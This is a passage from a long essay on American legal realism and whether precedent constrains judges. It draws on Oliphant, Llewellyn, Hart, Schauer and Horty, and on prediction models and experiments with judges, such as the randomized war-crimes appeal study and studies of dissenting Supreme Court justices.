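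Moore's banking study had this problem too. Fuller noted that Moore recorded whether a note was secured and how long it had been overdue, but not the customer's credit standing. Moore defined the situation by what an observer could see, and Fuller thought those facts might matter least to the banker.

The best reply is that researchers who choose the wrong facts can discover their mistake. If trade and town fail to predict the results of new cases, researchers can test whether the relationship between the parties does. A judge who picks the wrong similarity between cases usually gets no such correction, because her choice helps decide who wins. Testing cannot show that a pattern is the only one that fits, but it can rule out many bad ones.

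### What judges say also affects what they do

Oliphant called judges' opinions "vocal behavior" and wanted scholars to look past them, but later judges read those opinions. Llewellyn observed that the first case in a new field can shape everything that follows. The judge may decide it because one party behaved disgracefully, but announce a flat rule that omits this behavior. Fuller, who summarizes Llewellyn's point, adds that the rule may then control hundreds of cases in which nobody behaved badly. Organized interests sometimes make sure that a suitable case comes up first.

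A researcher who left the opinions out of the table of cases would see very different facts followed by the same result and be unable to explain why. The obvious solution is to add a column for what earlier courts had said. Llewellyn would have accepted this, since he could not understand how anyone could think that rules had no influence on judges. Oliphant could accept it too, because an earlier opinion is one of the things a judge reacts to. But the table would then include stated rules as a possible cause of decisions, and researchers would have to find out how much they matter.

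### Can a judge follow a pattern?

Even a perfectly accurate pattern has the same weakness as Llewellyn's test of how future cases will come out. It helps the assistant baker's lawyer, but the judge cannot learn from it whether she should enforce the promise.

Fuller made this point with department stores. Thousands of stores take back goods that customers no longer want. If one store refuses and the customer sues, the judge has to know whether the stores were being generous or whether customers had come to regard a refund as their right. She can't find this out by counting returns, because the habit is the same in both cases. Fuller thought she would learn more from how stores treated a plainly unreasonable customer than from another thousand ordinary refunds.

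A judge may also understand a practice and refuse to follow it. Many people think a gambler ought to pay his debts, but a court may decline to make him. If people generally believed that a handshake created a contract, a court could still require something in writing because handshakes are too easy to lie about.

These examples are a stronger objection to Moore than to Oliphant, whose pattern consists of what earlier courts did. A judge who thinks that courts should treat like cases alike has a reason to follow that pattern, even though no court has ever stated it. Kikuchi classifies Oliphant's view as stare decisis of results, as opposed to stare decisis of rules. On that view, a judge who enforced the assistant's promise would depart from precedent, no matter what sentences she could quote in support.

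Studying facts and outcomes only works when the new case clearly belongs to one of the groups. If the owner of the bakery sells it, stays on as its paid manager and promises not to compete after he leaves, he is both a seller and an employee. To decide his case, the judge has to know why the two groups came out differently. If the reason was that a buyer pays for the customers, she should probably enforce the promise. If it was that nobody should have to give up his trade, she might not. The table of results doesn't contain the reason, and if she works it out and writes it down, she is stating a rule again.

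Oliphant did not think that judges should simply repeat past results. He admired the intuition of the older judges but argued that intuition had become unreliable. A person's experience covers at most one lifetime, and often hardly extends beyond one class, occupation or even family. People also remember what suits their temperament and interests. These limits were tolerable in a simple society, but a modern judge cannot understand banking or manufacturing just by living near a bank or a factory. A regular pattern in recent decisions might therefore reflect the judges' own prejudices.

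Oliphant's solution was to study the business as well as the cases. In 1923 he had discussed a carmaker that promises to buy all the tires it needs for a year at a fixed price, without saying how many. The price of rubber rises, and the tire seller refuses to deliver. Some precedents support finding a contract, while others support finding the promise too vague to be one. Oliphant wanted someone to find out how manufacturers plan. If they have to know the cost of tires before they can decide how many cars to make, such an agreement is useful, and a court has a reason to enforce it.

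Such facts can improve a judge's decision, but she still has to decide whether the law should help manufacturers plan, and what to do if the same rule ruins tire sellers. Cohen thought she had to make that choice on ethical grounds, and Oliphant's method gives her better information for making it.

### Computers and the sixth step

Researchers have since tested predictions on thousands of cases, though seldom in the way Oliphant's method requires. In *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared how well legal experts and a statistical model predicted the US Supreme Court's decisions in the term that began in 2002. The model got 75% of the outcomes right and the experts 59%. The model used six facts about each case, such as the court it came from, the area of law and whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, but no precedents.

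This was a forecast made before the decisions, and it counts against the view that legal expertise is the best guide to the Supreme Court. It supports the view that general features of a case and the justices' leanings predict results. But because the model used almost no information about what had happened between the parties, it doesn't test Oliphant's claim about the facts of disputes.

The accuracy is also less impressive than it sounds, because the Supreme Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so always guessing "reverse" would do well in most recent terms. The model in Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman's *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017) correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes over almost two centuries. Over the last hundred years of that period, it beat a simple guess based on recent decisions by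 only about five percentage points.

Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues came closer to Oliphant's idea in *Predicting Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016). They trained a program on the text of 584 cases and had it predict whether the court had found a violation. The court had found one in half the cases, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The program was right 79% of the time on average, and the court's account of the facts was the most useful part of the text for predicting the outcome. They took this as support for the realist view that judges respond to the facts.

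However, the program read the facts from the published judgment, which the court wrote after the case was over, so it may have detected how judges describe a case when they are going to find a violation. In *Using Machine Learning to Predict Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2020), Masha Medvedeva and colleagues trained programs on older cases and tested them on later ones. Average accuracy was between 58% and 68%. A program that knew only the judges' surnames was right about 65% of the time, which is consistent with Frank's view that decisions depend partly on who the judge is.

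Most later work has the same weakness. In 2023, Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and found that only about 7% actually predicted court decisions. The others mostly gave their programs text that did not exist until the court had decided.

Predicting decisions accurately from facts recorded in advance would not prove the realists right, because formalists also expect the facts to predict the result when judges apply the rules to them. To distinguish the two theories, researchers have to find facts that predict decisions even though the stated rules make them irrelevant, or similar cases that come out the same way under conflicting rules. Oliphant's cases on promises not to compete were evidence of this kind, because no opinion had mentioned the difference between an employee and a seller.

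## If precedent is so flexible, why are most cases predictable?

Cardozo, who handled the old cases freely in *MacPherson v. Buick*, wrote in 1924 that legal rules had "predestined" about 90% of cases. *Legal Realism and 'Working' Rules* (Frydrych, 2022) notes that by 1960 Llewellyn agreed that a considerable share of American appeals were "foredoomed". These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that a skilled judge can usually find authority for either side. If she could, lawyers would seldom know what to tell their clients, and insurers would rarely pay claims without contesting them.

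### Disputes that never reach a judge

The realists took most of their examples from published reports of appeals, which are an unusual sample of disputes. When the law is clear, the side that expects to lose has little reason to pay for a lawsuit, so it gives in or settles. Doubtful cases are therefore more common in court than among disputes in general (the selection effect). Schauer points out in *Legal Realism Untamed* (2013) that this selection begins before there is any dispute. He would prefer to pay his taxes after April 15, but the deadline is so clear that it would never occur to him that he had a dispute with the tax authorities.

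A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes about lost or stolen property. In 950 of them, the law is clear and the parties settle. The other 50 go to court, and 25 of those could go either way. In the other 25, the law is clear, but one side has misjudged it or wants to delay the outcome. The losers then appeal in 20 of the doubtful cases and 5 of the clear ones.

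| Invented example | Number | Could go either way | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disputes | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |
| Disputes that go to court | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Disputes that go to appeal | 25 | 20 | 80% |

The law left the outcome open in one dispute in forty, but someone who read only the appeals would think it did so in four out of five.

Llewellyn told his students in 1930 that litigated cases bear the same relation to ordinary disputes "as does homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, to our normal life." The Supreme Court of the United States is especially selective. When Schauer described its work in 2009, the justices were choosing barely more than seventy cases a year from over nine thousand requests, less than 1%. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes once told a colleague that at the constitutional level "ninety percent of any decision is emotional." He and Cardozo could both have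 been right, since Cardozo was writing about courts in general.

The selection effect also makes it hard to learn much from how often each side wins. George Priest and Benjamin Klein, who published the standard modern account in 1984, argued that plaintiffs would tend to win about half the cases that go to judgment. If a new precedent helps bicycle owners, repairers will settle the claims they now expect to lose, leaving the courts with a new set of close cases. Other economists have since shown that the rate need not be near half, but a court that found for owners exactly half the time might still be applying very clear law.

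The example assumes that 950 of the disputes are clear, so it does not prove that the law is mostly clear. People also settle doubtful claims when a lawsuit would cost more than the bicycle. A researcher who knew only that the parties had stayed out of court could not tell whether the claim was clear or doubtful, but the terms of the settlement would help. An owner with a clear claim should get nearly the full price, while one with an even chance might accept half.

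Schauer's clearest examples also involve enacted text. No twenty-eight-year-old runs for the US Senate, because the Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty. A precedent has no such fixed wording, so a skeptic could accept that the Constitution settles many questions and still doubt that old cases do. But some precedents seem to settle questions in the same way. After *MacPherson*, a lawyer for a New York carmaker would have had little to gain from fighting a claim on the same facts.

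### Hart's reply

The best-known philosophical reply to the realists is in *The Concept of Law* (1961), by H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford professor of jurisprudence. In chapter 7, Hart argued that law in any large group must work mainly through general rules, since officials cannot give every person separate orders. This works only if most people can usually recognize which acts the rules cover.

Hart gave the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a toy car with an electric motor may or may not be one. He thought that every rule has a settled core and an uncertain edge, which he called its "open texture". A judge has to choose only at the edge, much as a lawmaker does. People can follow the rule in core cases without asking a judge.

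Hart extended this to precedent. He conceded that lawyers have no single method for finding the rule of a case and no uniquely correct wording for it, and that later judges may narrow or widen the rule. But he thought there was very little doubt about the rule in the vast majority of decided cases, and that English courts had drawn a great many rules from precedents that were as definite as any statute. Neither Hart nor Llewellyn, who had the opposite impression, gave a count.

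Hart also attacked the idea that a legal rule is only a prediction of what courts will do. Drivers treat the rule about red lights as a standard and criticize anyone who breaks it, rather than just expecting other people to stop. Judges use rules in this way too. A chess player may move a bishop without thinking about how bishops move, but she would take the move back if someone showed her that it broke the rules. Hart thought a judge who decides by intuition could be following a rule in the same sense, if she was already disposed to observe it. This is a good answer to anyone who infers from Hutcheson's hunches that rules had no influence on him, but it doesn't show that judges actually change their decisions when shown that they break a rule.

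Hart's third argument was that a skeptic who thinks law consists only of court decisions must be able to say who counts as a court. A stranger who ordered Pell to pay for the stolen bicycle would not be deciding a case, because no rule gives him the authority. So anyone who believes in courts already believes in some legal rules. This refutes a skeptic who denies that there are any legal rules, but few realists went that far. A judge can hold office under clear rules and still have great freedom in how she applies precedent.

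Hart also answered the claim that a case means whatever the later judge takes it to mean. In many games the scorer's ruling is final. The players still keep track of the score, using the same rule as the scorer, who can make mistakes even though nobody can reverse them. If the scorer awarded points as he pleased, they would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion". In his conclusion about illusory precedents, Frank confuses having the last word with having no standard to apply.

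Hart called rule skeptics disappointed absolutists because they had expected rules to settle everything and, when that proved false, concluded that rules didn't settle anything.

### Which cases did the realists mean?

In *Naturalizing Jurisprudence* (2007), the legal philosopher Brian Leiter argues that Hart misread the realists as defining the concept of law, when they were describing how judges decide cases. On his reading, they thought the law was indeterminate only in the cases worth litigating, especially those that reach the appeal courts. The realists' texts give him good support. Llewellyn limited his claims in 1931 to cases "doubtful enough to make litigation respectable", and Radin later limited his to "marginal cases".

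If Leiter is right, Hart and the realists agreed that most law works smoothly outside court and that judges have real choices in the remaining, doubtful cases. They still disagreed about how many doubtful cases there are and why they exist. Hart traced the doubt mainly to words such as "vehicle", while the realists, as Leiter reads them, traced it to the methods lawyers use to decide which rule a precedent contains. The New York judges argued about whether a coffee urn was "inherently dangerous", which is Hart's kind of question. But Hunt and Rapallo also disagreed about whether the case of the mislabeled poison had anything to do with danger in general, and agreeing on the meaning of "dangerous" would not have settled that.

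The defense works better for some realists than for others. Cohen's claim that infinitely many rules fit any set of decisions applies to clear cases as much as to doubtful ones. Frank thought there were fewer easy cases than most people assumed.

Even the limited claim was a serious challenge to what many lawyers believed. The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for decades that hard cases have right answers too, and critics of Supreme Court decisions still commonly accuse the justices of legal mistakes rather than of having the wrong values. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, thinks the realists' argument leaves this belief partly intact. If lawyers can build equally good arguments for both sides, it follows that people with normal abilities and training cannot tell which answer is correct, but not that neither is. He thinks the realists' basic message survives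 for practical purposes, and that seems right, because a judge cannot be guided by an answer that nobody can find. But he thinks a lawyer's view of whether such answers exist can have substantial practical consequences.

### What steadies an appeal court

Llewellyn came to think that lawyers had taken the skepticism too far. According to Rohan (1963), he believed that American lawyers were suffering a "crisis in confidence" because they feared that the courts had all but given up precedent and were deciding each appeal as they liked. He wrote *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), a book about appeals, to persuade them that they were wrong. He argued that the results of appeals were highly "reckonable", meaning that a good lawyer could estimate them fairly well, though never with certainty.

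His explanation was a list of fourteen "major steadying factors". Laurance Hyde, the chief justice of Missouri, picked out ten of them in a comment on the book:

- training that has conditioned the judges to think as lawyers
- legal doctrine
- known techniques for using doctrine
- the judges' sense of responsibility for justice
- the duty to publish a written opinion
- a frozen record from the trial
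- issues that the lawyers have narrowed and phrased in advance
- argument from both sides
- decision by a group
- judges who are honest and secure in their jobs

Several of these factors limit the personal influences that Frank emphasized. Appellate judges work from a fixed written record, so they don't encounter the beards and accents that he thought swayed trial judges. A judge with an odd reaction to the case also has to persuade colleagues who probably don't share it. Both points apply much less to a trial judge sitting alone, and Llewellyn thought that personal quirks had more influence in trial courts.

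Lawyers' shared training narrows the range of readings that occur to them. Dagan (2015), in *Doctrinal Categories, Legal Realism, and the Rule of Law*, argues that true realists never denied that doctrine is stable at a given time and place. He attributes this stability to lawyers' shared background understandings, and says the realists valued it because it guides the public and limits what officials can do. Two lawyers from 1950 would probably have read the poison case in much the same way, though a lawyer from 1850 might have read it very differently.

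Most of the factors on Llewellyn's list could make decisions predictable even if precedent never changed an outcome. If *Moss v. Pell* vanished from the law reports, the same judges might well order the next careless repairer to pay, and lawyers would still predict it. The list is therefore a good explanation of why appeals are predictable, but doctrine and the techniques for using it are the only factors in which precedent plays much of a role.

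Llewellyn also attributed the regularity to what he called "situation sense". He thought that a good judge looks past the individual litigants to the type of situation they are in, and that the situation, properly understood, suggests a sensible rule. The judge should ignore "fireside equities", such as the fact that a poor widow is suing a railroad. If judges generally saw the same situation in the same way, they would reach similar results even if they were free to choose among precedents.

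Rohan doubted that a judge could sort the facts so neatly. In discussing *MacPherson*, Llewellyn treated Buick's record of eighty thousand wheels without a failure as a fact that merely made the company look sympathetic. Rohan replied that a company's safety record is relevant to whether it was careless. He also noticed that most of Llewellyn's examples came from commercial law, Llewellyn's specialty, and that the judge who saw the situation correctly was often an expert in the business concerned. Situation sense cannot explain why ordinary judges agree if only an expert can see the situation correctly.

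### The speed limit that nobody posts

Llewellyn had offered another explanation in 1930. He distinguished "paper rules", the ones in the law books, from the "real" or "working" rules that describe or guide what officials do. A lawyer who knows the working rule can predict decisions that would surprise someone who has read only the books. The pattern Oliphant found in the cases on promises not to compete fits this idea well.

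Schauer uses highway speed limits to show why this matters. The posted limit may be 65 miles an hour, but the police rarely stop anyone driving below 75, so the working limit is 74. A driver doing 67 has an easy case, and everyone involved knows it, so the case never reaches a judge. The hard cases involve speeds near 74 or a complication such as erratic driving. Selection still keeps easy cases out of court, but they are easy because of a rule that appears in no law book.

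Schauer uses the term "dislocated determinacy" for law that is predictable for reasons other than its official content. This possibility undermines Leiter's reconciliation of realism with Hart, which assumes that the clear disputes outside court are clear because of the written law. In one of Schauer's examples, Bernard Wolfman and his collaborators studied the votes of Justice William O. Douglas, a former realist professor, in federal income tax cases. They argued that Douglas in effect applied a rule that the taxpayer wins, whatever the tax code indicated. If five justices had voted that way, the government would have stopped pursuing many claims that were valid under the code. Tax law would have looked settled and predictable, but mostly because of how the justices voted rather than what the code said.

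Schauer says it is an empirical question whether many areas of law are like this. He thinks his examples suggest that departures from paper rules are common, but he allows that they could be so rare that they tell us little about law in general. They could also be so frequent in some areas that nobody could understand the law there without them. He also gives examples of paper rules that held. Courts sometimes enforce the literal words of a statute even when the result seems silly, as the Supreme Court did with a requirement to file "prior to December 31".

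Schauer observes that where the posted speed limit is 60, the working limit is often 69, and where it is 55, the working limit is often 64. Hardly anyone obeys the sign, but the police seem to add nine to the official number, so changing the sign would change how fast people can drive without being stopped. A precedent could work the same way. Judges might regularly allow exceptions that the earlier court never mentioned and still decide differently than they would have without the case. A gap between the paper rule and the practice is therefore weak evidence that the paper rule has no effect.

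Frydrych objects that Schauer has combined two conflicting realist ideas. One is that judges follow unwritten working rules, and the other is that factors outside the law, including a judge's personality and politics, affect decisions. Frydrych argues that if such factors can change the outcome of a case that falls under a working rule, the judge is deciding on some further ground and the case isn't necessarily easy. The working rule would then not make the law determinate. He also asks what happens when the police have one working rule and the judges another.

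Frydrych rejects the reply that a rule can be determinate without being applied mechanically, but the reply seems better than he allows. An officer in a bad mood may ticket a driver doing 67, but if this happens once in a thousand times, drivers can still rely on the working limit. People settle disputes because they think one result is very likely, even if it isn't certain. His objection is much stronger against a realist who believes that personal factors often decide cases, because that realist cannot also explain predictability by saying that judges steadily follow unwritten rules.

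### When the new case is even stronger

Some philosophers and computer scientists think a precedent can settle a new dispute by itself in at least one situation, when the side that won the old case has an even stronger case in the new one. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, formalized it in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011). He built on the legal philosopher Grant Lamond's account of precedent and on computer programs that represent a case as a list of factors, each favoring one side.

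The bicycle cases can serve as an example, with p for factors that favor the owner (the plaintiff) and d for factors that favor the keeper (the defendant):

- p1: a paid keeper left the goods unlocked.
- p2: the keeper knew about recent thefts nearby.
- d1: a thief, not the keeper, took the goods.
- d2: the owner had read a warning that there was no lock.

| Case | For the owner | For the keeper | Result |
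|---|---|---|---|
| *Moss v. Pell* | p1 | d1 | The owner won |
| New case with known thefts | p1, p2 | d1 | The owner must win |
| Quill's case | p1 | d1, d2 | Open |

In *Moss v. Pell*, the court decided that p1 outweighed d1. To find for the keeper in the case with known thefts, a judge would have to hold that d1 outweighs p1 and p2 together. Because p2 can only help the owner, d1 would then also outweigh p1 alone, which contradicts *Moss v. Pell*. The judge must therefore find for the owner, even if she thinks *Moss v. Pell* was wrong.

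Quill's case is different because of the warning sign. A judge can hold that d1 and d2 together outweigh p1 without contradicting the earlier decision, but she can also find for the customer. Either decision becomes a precedent that limits later judges. If she finds for Quill, a later repairer with the same sign and another point in his favor must win too.

Horty's version also gives weight to the reason the earlier court stated, which offers a modest defense of judicial opinions against Oliphant. Suppose that Pell had known about recent thefts, but the court rested its decision only on the fact that a paid keeper left the goods unlocked. Now an owner sues a repairer who had not heard of any thefts. Her case is weaker than Moss's, so a judge who looked only at the facts and the result would be free to decide against her. Under Horty's account, the judge is bound to decide for her, because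 the earlier court held that p1 was enough to outweigh d1.

A single precedent settles more when the loser had a stronger case. Suppose five factors favor owners and five favor keepers. A case can contain any selection of them, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. *Moss v. Pell* settles every combination that includes p1 and has no factor for the keeper except possibly d1. The owner's other four factors may be present or absent, so it settles 2^4 × 2 = 32 combinations, or about 3%. If the court had found for Moss on the same ground despite four factors in Pell's favor, the decision would settle 2^4 × 2^4 = 256 combinations, or 25%. Like the earlier count of possible rules, these percentages are not the odds that a real dispute will be settled, since some combinations are much more common than others.

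This kind of constraint would be nearly invisible in the law reports. A repairer who did everything Pell did, and also knew about the thefts, will probably pay without going to court. The repairer who goes to court is the one whose case differs from Pell's because he had a sign.

### Who decides what a case contains?

A realist can accept every step of Horty's proof and still object that it begins with a list of factors, when a judge must first decide which factors a case contains. If Quill's customer glanced at the sign while talking on the phone, the judge may find that the customer read a warning or merely saw a notice. If the yard had a gate with a latch, the judge has to decide whether Quill left the bicycle unlocked. Frank's Judge Mild used such choices to reach the result he wanted.

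The New York judges had the same freedom in deciding whether a product was "inherently dangerous." They decided that a coffee urn was, after refusing to extend the poison case to a steam boiler, and Cardozo and Bartlett disagreed about a car. Several of these cases look straightforward if that factor is taken as given, because little reasoning remains once a judge has decided whether the product is inherently dangerous.

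A judge can also add a factor that no earlier court mentioned. In the case with known thefts, the judge might point out that the bicycle's owner lived next door and could easily have taken it home. If that counts in the keeper's favor, precedent no longer settles the case. Horty's logic cannot determine whether it counts, so the judge would need an independent limit on what can matter, such as Bloustein's idea that settled law makes some rules legally impossible.

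Earlier decisions can also limit how judges describe the facts. If a court has held that a yard with a latched gate was unlocked, then by the same kind of argument a yard with an open gate must count as unlocked too. But someone could still dispute whether the gate was open. Such disputes end only where people agree about what they see, as they agree that a car is a vehicle. Horty's account therefore depends on Hart's settled core, which it cannot provide.

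How much freedom this leaves a judge depends on the evidence and on whether she sits at trial or on appeal. A trial judge who hears conflicting witnesses can often find the fact she needs, and an appeal court will rarely disturb her finding. Appeal judges have to take most of the facts from the trial record. If everyone agrees that Quill's shop had no sign, a judge who wants him to win cannot find that it had one. She has to point to another difference from *Moss v. Pell* that she is willing to defend in public.

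## Does precedent change how judges actually decide?

To tell whether a precedent constrained a judge, researchers would need to know how she would have decided the same case without it. They can't observe this in real courts, because each judge decides each case only once. Some researchers instead give many judges the same invented case and vary the precedent at random. Others study justices who openly opposed a precedent, to see whether they followed it when the same issue came up again.

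### Two generals and two precedents

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 32 US federal judges at a Harvard seminar 55 minutes to decide an appeal from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They adapted the case from a real one. A general had sent ammunition, fuel and officers to an armed group in a neighboring country, knowing that the group was killing civilians. The trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The only question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to show that he "specifically directed" his help at the crimes, which both sides agreed he had not done.

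Each judge received one of two earlier decisions by the tribunal's appeals chamber, chosen at random. In *Vasiljević*, the chamber had defined aiding and abetting as acts "specifically directed" to assist a crime, which helped the general. In *Šainović*, it had said that specific direction was not required, which helped the prosecution. Both were weak precedents, because a judge could distinguish either one on the ground that the defendants in the earlier cases had been much closer to the crimes, and could dismiss the helpful words as dicta.

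The experiment also varied the defendant, a general. Horvat, a Croat, had expressed deep regret and later worked for reconciliation. Vuković, a Serb, had told the trial court that his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. A man's attitude after a war has no bearing on whether he committed a crime during it. Law professors surveyed about the experiment expected the precedent to matter more than the choice of defendant.

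The study's *Online Appendix* (2026) lists every judge's decision. The number who upheld the conviction in each group was:

| | Precedent for the general | Precedent for the prosecution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvat (sympathetic) | 3 of 6 | 4 of 11 | 7 of 17 |
| Vuković (unsympathetic) | 6 of 8 | 7 of 7 | 13 of 15 |
| Total | 9 of 14 | 11 of 18 | 20 of 32 |

The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 87% of the time and Horvat's 41% of the time. The precedent made almost no difference. Judges upheld the conviction 61% of the time when the precedent supported it and 64% of the time when it did not.

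The groups are small, so the 95% margin of error is about 29 points either way for the gap between the defendants and about 34 points for the gap between the precedents. The defendant almost certainly mattered, but the study could easily have missed a precedent effect as large as one decision in four. Three judges also seem to have entered the wrong vote, since their written reasons support the opposite result. Correcting their votes reduces the gap between the defendants to 40 points. It also means that slightly fewer judges upheld the conviction with the precedent that supported it (67%) than with the other precedent (79%).

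None of this was apparent from the judges' reasons. Twenty of them discussed the precedent, but only one mentioned the general's character, in a passing remark about remorse. Of the eleven who discussed *Šainović*, all five with the hateful general followed it, but only three of the six with the regretful one did. One judge in Vuković's case admitted that the helpful statement was dicta and proposed to turn it into law. One judge in Horvat's case thought the question was still open, and another pointed out that the earlier defendant had been at the scene. Eleven judges are too few to establish a pattern, but this is how Llewellyn said lawyers treat welcome and unwelcome precedents.

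*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares the American judges with 91 students at elite US law schools who decided the same case. Unlike the judges, the students were influenced by the precedent and not by the defendant's character. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested a language model on the case and found the same pattern as in the students. The students' results fit Llewellyn's guess that precedent mainly binds lawyers who lack the skill to avoid it. But students know that law exams reward them for applying the cases they are given, and they may have treated the experiment as an exam.

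### A precedent on identical facts

One could object that the American judges were right to give little weight to such weak precedents. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues addressed this objection in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020) by adding a much stronger precedent. They ran the appeal with judges in Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany and India and combined the results with the American ones, for a total of 299 judges. A journal published the study in 2021 as *Judges in the Lab*.

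Outside the United States, about one in five judges received the decision from the real case that the experiment was based on, with the names changed. In that decision, the appeals chamber acquitted a general on the same facts because he had not specifically directed his help at the crimes. A judge could not distinguish the decision or call its reasoning dicta, so if she accepted it as a precedent, she had to acquit.

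Most judges who received a precedent against the conviction still upheld it, at a rate only six percentage points lower than judges whose precedent supported the conviction. With the weaker precedent for the general, the rate was five points lower. Differences this large would often arise by chance (p = .16 and p = .19). The gap between the two defendants was nine points (p = .06), far smaller than in the American study. An irrelevant number had a clearer effect. The sentencing instructions used 10, 25 or 40 years as an example, and judges who saw a larger number tended to choose a longer sentence (p < .01).

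Spamann and colleagues estimated that the odds of upholding the conviction were between 0.7 and 4 times as high with the supporting precedent as with the strongest contrary one. If 78% of judges uphold the conviction when the precedent is against it, for example, then between 71% and 93% would uphold it when the precedent supports it. The results are therefore compatible with precedent having no effect or with it changing about one decision in seven. They rule out the orthodox view, under which nearly every judge given the contrary precedent on identical facts would have acquitted.

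The case was less evenly balanced than the researchers had hoped. The judges upheld 81% of the convictions, perhaps, the researchers suspect, because the gravity of the crimes impressed them. All the precedents were also horizontal, meaning they came from the same court, and the real tribunal allowed its appeals chamber to depart from its own decisions for strong enough reasons. A judge who thought the acquittal was a disgrace might have believed she was entitled to reject it.

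Judges trained in the common law gave precedent no more weight than other judges did, despite their doctrine of stare decisis. All the Indian judges who received the decision acquitting the general voted to convict.

China was the exception, despite its ban on citing past decisions. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) report that 60% of the Chinese judges given the strongest precedent for the general reversed his conviction, compared with 14% and 18% of those given the other two precedents. Only 29% of the 48 judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons. The Chinese judges apparently followed a precedent they seldom cited, unlike the American judges, who cited precedents that apparently had no effect on them.

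This is the best experimental evidence that a precedent can change a judge's decision, but it probably depends on only about ten judges, since the researchers gave the strongest precedent to half as many people as each of the others. The result also comes from just one of the six countries that used this precedent, and looking at six countries separately gives more chances to find a striking result by luck. The difference is large enough that luck alone doesn't explain it very well, but the study should be repeated with more Chinese judges before anyone bases a theory on it.

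### Whose law covers the accident?

War crimes cases are far from most judges' daily work, so Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a case about a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both people involved lived in the other state. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied, which mattered because one state capped the damages the injured person could recover.

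Some judges had to imagine sitting in Wyoming, which follows the traditional rule of applying the law of the place where the accident happened. The others had to imagine sitting in South Dakota, whose looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Here that pointed to the state where both people lived. American courts developed most of this law through their own decisions, so the experiment comes closer than the war crimes appeal to testing whether judges apply established case law.

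About 77% of the judges in Wyoming followed the rule, but fewer than half of those in South Dakota followed the standard. Many of the South Dakota judges instead applied the law of the place of the accident, as Wyoming's rule required. Changing the governing law therefore changed the choice of at most about one judge in four. With around thirty judges in each state, the margin of error is about 23 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

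Klerman and Spamann found "at best weak evidence" that the law mattered or that rules constrain judges more than standards. In their 2019 working paper, they had called the evidence on rules and standards stronger than the evidence that law matters at all. They registered their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

The experiment also varied which party deserved sympathy, with no detectable effect, so the large effect of the general's character may not carry over to ordinary lawsuits. But the judges tended to choose the law that would compensate the injured person in full, whoever that was. In a law blog summary posted by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann describe this as a bias toward plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard.

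Oddly, many judges in South Dakota applied a rule that the state had abandoned. They may have thought it natural to apply the law of the place where an accident happened, or they may have remembered the old rule from law school. Either way, something besides the law in front of them and the parties' sympathetic qualities guided their decisions.

### Alone with a screen

The judges in these experiments worked without most of the things that Llewellyn thought steadied an appeal court. They had no colleagues to persuade, no higher court to reverse them, and no prospect of having their reasons published. The reasons were also short, averaging only 94 words among the Americans in the war crimes study. Judge Wald's colleagues sometimes changed their minds because they could not write an opinion that supported their first decision, but a judge can support almost any decision in 94 words.

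The judges also had little time. Each precedent in the war crimes appeal ran to more than 15,000 words, so they could read only the passages that the lawyers' briefs pointed out. The law was also unfamiliar to them, and an experiment that gives judges a precedent they have never seen cannot measure how much familiar cases shape their hunches.

The experiments therefore test how precedent affects a judge who is alone, in a hurry and free from consequences. Klerman and Spamann likewise describe their result as evidence that law has limited force without appeals or public scrutiny. The findings are still useful because many real judges work in much the same way. Spamann and colleagues note that judges sitting alone decide many ordinary cases in about an hour, without a hearing.

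In one experiment in working courts, law students wrote Wikipedia articles about more than 150 Irish Supreme Court decisions, and researchers put a random half of the articles online. According to *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022), judges then cited the decisions with online articles over 20% more often and wrote opinions whose wording resembled the articles. But changes in citations and wording don't show that precedent changed the results, because judges who find a new case on Wikipedia may use it to support a result they would have reached anyway.

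### Justices who lost the first time

Political scientists have a different way to find out what a judge would have done without a precedent. They look at US Supreme Court justices who dissented from the decision that set it, because those justices are on record as disagreeing with it. When the same point comes up again, the precedent has probably changed a justice's vote if she follows it, but not if she votes as she did in dissent.

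In *Majority Rule or Minority Will* (1999), Harold Spaeth and Jeffrey Segal applied this test to about 2,400 votes. They took landmark decisions and a sample of ordinary ones from the Court's whole history and followed the dissenters into later cases on the same issues. The former dissenters voted for the precedent about 12% of the time and otherwise stuck to the position they had taken in dissent.

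This is the strongest evidence against the claim that horizontal precedent constrains judges. It comes from real cases, in which judges worked with colleagues and full briefs and published their opinions, so the usual reasons for discounting laboratory results do not apply.

But the figure depends on what counts as following a precedent. When a justice distinguished the earlier case and so reached the result she preferred, Spaeth and Segal generally counted her as voting her preference. That is sometimes right, but it is a mistake when the new case really is different. Suppose former dissenters cast 100 votes, and 12 of them support the precedent. If the precedent settled the case for only 40 of those votes, and all 12 were among the 40, the justices followed it 30% of the time when it applied, rather than 12%. To calculate the real rate, a researcher would need to know which cases a precedent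 settles, and the realists had argued that lawyers cannot agree about that.

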